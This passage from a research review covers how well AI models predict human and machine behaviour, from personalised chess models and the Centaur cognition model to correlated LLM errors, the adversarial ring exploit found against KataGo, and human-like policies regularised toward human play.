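Some of the remaining error comes from players' inconsistency. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Imitate with Less*, point out that a player won't always make the same move in the same position, so the highest possible accuracy for amateurs is far below 100%. That limit is hard to estimate because most positions occur only once. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) criticises accuracy as a measure because it does not capture the natural variability of people's decisions.

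### How many games does it take to model one player?

Maia predicts the moves that players of a certain strength tend to make. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues, 2020) tries to predict individual players by training a separate copy of Maia further on each player's games. The table compares these personal models with the general version of Maia closest to each player's strength. Each row covers different players.

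| Games the player had played | General model | Personal model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

Using personal models trained on 1,000 games gave worse predictions than using no personal model. McIlroy-Young and colleagues suspect that the models had learned accidental features of those games. Accuracy was still improving at 40,000 games, but the increase from 20,000 to 40,000 raised it by less than two percentage points.

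Recognising a player takes much less evidence. When 400 personal models each predicted the moves in 100 games by an unnamed player, the most accurate model was that player's own 98% of the time. Using only the player's serious mistakes raised this to 99%, so people's errors are at least as distinctive as their good moves.

Small differences in accuracy are enough to identify a player because they add up over many moves. Suppose a model predicts 55% of its own player's moves and 50% of anyone else's. After about 600 moves, or roughly 15 games, an observer who only counts correct predictions can tell whether the moves are that player's at odds of 20 to 1. But the models had already learned from thousands of games by most of these players.

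Tang and colleagues reduced the number of games needed from a new player to 20:

1. They trained a later version of Maia on many "prototype" players with long records. The model learned a separate list of numbers for each prototype that describes how that person plays.
2. Another network compared the new player's games with those of the prototypes. The new player's list started as a blend of the most similar ones.
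3. They adjusted this list to fit the new player's games, and left the rest of the model unchanged.

With 20 games, accuracy rose from 51.5% to 53.2%, about the same gain as McIlroy-Young and colleagues got from 5,000. Using 500 games raised it only to 53.7%. Continued training without prototypes reached only 51.9% with 20 games. Most of the evidence came from other individuals, as it did when ToMnet learned from populations of simulated agents. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* reports that each prototype needed around 2,500 games.

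A model of one person may also have to predict how that person behaves with someone new. *Amadeus* (Hanna, 2026) modelled eight elite chess players, including Magnus Carlsen, using only their games against people outside the group. It then had the models play each other and compared those games with 1,609 real games between the eight players. One method reproduced the players' choice of openings well enough that, of the 40,320 ways to assign the models to the players, the correct one matched the real openings best. But this method hardly improved predictions of who won, and a method that did improve them helped less with the openings.

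### Predicting people in psychology experiments

Chess players share a goal and a set of rules. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tried to predict people across a much wider range of tasks. They rewrote 160 psychology experiments as text, including more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people, and trained the language model Llama 3.1 to predict those choices. The resulting model, Centaur, predicts each choice from the experiment's instructions and what the person has done so far in the session.

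The table converts the model's average penalties into the typical probability the model gave to a person's actual choice. The rows can't be compared with each other because the tasks offer different numbers of options.

| What was new in the test | Centaur | Llama before this training | Model designed for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The people | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| The story that framed the task | 60% | 53% | 54% |
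| The number of options | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| The whole subject (logical reasoning) | 19% | 15% | None |

Centaur predicted the behaviour of new people in familiar experiments better than the specialised models did in all but one case. The specialised models also worked less well when the task changed. The model designed for choices between two options did badly when people had three, while Centaur remained accurate.

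Centaur's critics mostly dispute what these results show about the human mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, because it proposes no mental mechanism. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that a system that thinks and one that doesn't may look equivalent if researchers compare only their outputs. Even if both objections are right, Centaur's forecasts are no less accurate.

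*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) distinguishes between predicting a person's next choice and simulating a whole session, in which the model has to build on its own earlier choices. In a task where the better option changed partway through, Centaur predicted the next choices of a simple simulated learner better than Llama did, but in some of the sessions it simulated, it never adapted to the change. On a card-sorting test that was not in Centaur's training data, a specialised model was better at both prediction and simulation. High accuracy one step ahead therefore doesn't show that a model can predict what someone will do after 50 steps.

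Simulated participants can still be useful. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents developed theories of human choice by running 50 experiments on Centaur, and the theories could carry over to experiments with people.

Centaur also has trouble predicting agents that don't behave like people. When Binz and colleagues had it play the observer in the adult version of the coin-sharing experiment, it correctly predicted about 64% of the human-like players' choices and 35% of the artificial players' choices. Its training data included this type of experiment, so it had learned from people's wrong guesses as well as their right ones. Its low score on the artificial players shows how closely it imitates human observers. A program trained to predict the players themselves could have learned all four rules equally well.

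People's inconsistency also limits how well they can be predicted outside chess. Hanna describes work by Park and colleagues, who built language-model versions of 1,052 real people from interviews and surveys. On new survey questions, the models matched the participants' answers 86% as well as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. At that rate, the model of a person who repeated 80% of their answers would predict about 69% of them.

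### Do learned policies fail in the same ways?

Test results from one AI model help predict another if both tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between models from the same developer or with the same underlying design. It was also higher between more accurate models, so as models improve, their remaining errors may become more alike.

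*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Because of this, the most common answer among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. An observer who had seen the other models' answers could therefore often predict which wrong answer a new model would give. However, many errors involved an option that looked right but wasn't, which may tempt people too.

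Some evidence suggests that models resemble one another more than people do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters. This comparison may exaggerate the difference, because the human figures come from other research that used different questions. Part of the correlation depends on the questions, since all sensible forecasters will be wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens.

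### Strong programs with rare failures

Shared errors help an observer only if someone has already seen them. A serious failure can stay hidden for a long time, as happened with programs that play the board game Go. The best of these programs have been far stronger than any person for years, and an observer who predicted that they would beat every amateur would have been right in almost every ordinary game.

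In 2022, researchers trained a program specifically to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It learned to set up positions in which KataGo's stones form a large ring. It then surrounds the ring, and KataGo doesn't detect the threat until it is too late to save the stones. People have since learned to win this way, and the method also works against some other leading Go programs. Ordinary amateurs can beat the program that discovered it.

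Watching more ordinary games would have been a slow way to find this weakness. By the rule of three, 10,000 wins in a row imply a failure rate below about 0.03%, but only for games of the same kind. An opponent who knows the weakness can deliberately create the position that exposes it, however rare that position is in ordinary play.

But the failure is fairly easy to predict once an observer knows about it. A program with a fixed policy will tend to repeat the mistake, while a strong human player who lost this way would probably watch for it in the next game. After the first few examples, a program's failures may therefore be easier to predict than a person's, although a person's may be easier to anticipate before any examples because other people can imagine them.

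### Human-like partners

Predictability matters most when two agents have to work together. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll et al., 2019) studied such cooperation in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and deliver soup. Programs trained with copies of themselves worked well together but much less well with people, because they had learned habits that depended on a partner with the same habits. Programs trained with an imitation of human players generally did better with people.

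The imitation helped these programs predict what a human partner would do. A higher score could come from the program adapting to the person, the person adapting to the program, or both, so the result doesn't show that people found the programs easier to predict.

Later methods make the program itself more human-like. They reward it for doing well but subtract a penalty for departing from a model of human play. If h(a) is the probability that a person would choose action a, and Q(a) is the reward the program expects from it, the best policy under one common version of the penalty is

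π(a) ∝ h(a) exp(Q(a)/λ)

The designer chooses λ, and a larger value keeps the program closer to human play. Monroe and colleagues note that Jacob and colleagues (2022) predicted human chess moves slightly better by adapting a chess program's search in a related way. Bakhtin and colleagues (2022) used this kind of penalty to train a program for a version of the board game Diplomacy without messages between players. Even with the penalty, the program achieved the top rating in a tournament with human players.

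Suppose people choose the left route 90% of the time, but the right route earns one point more. A program maximizes its points minus a penalty, which is λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its choices and a person's. With λ = 1, the program goes right 23% of the time, and with λ = 0.2 it goes right 94% of the time. The divergence also determines how soon an observer could tell the program from a person. To reach odds of 20 to 1, the observer would need to see about 41 choices from the first program and about two from the second.
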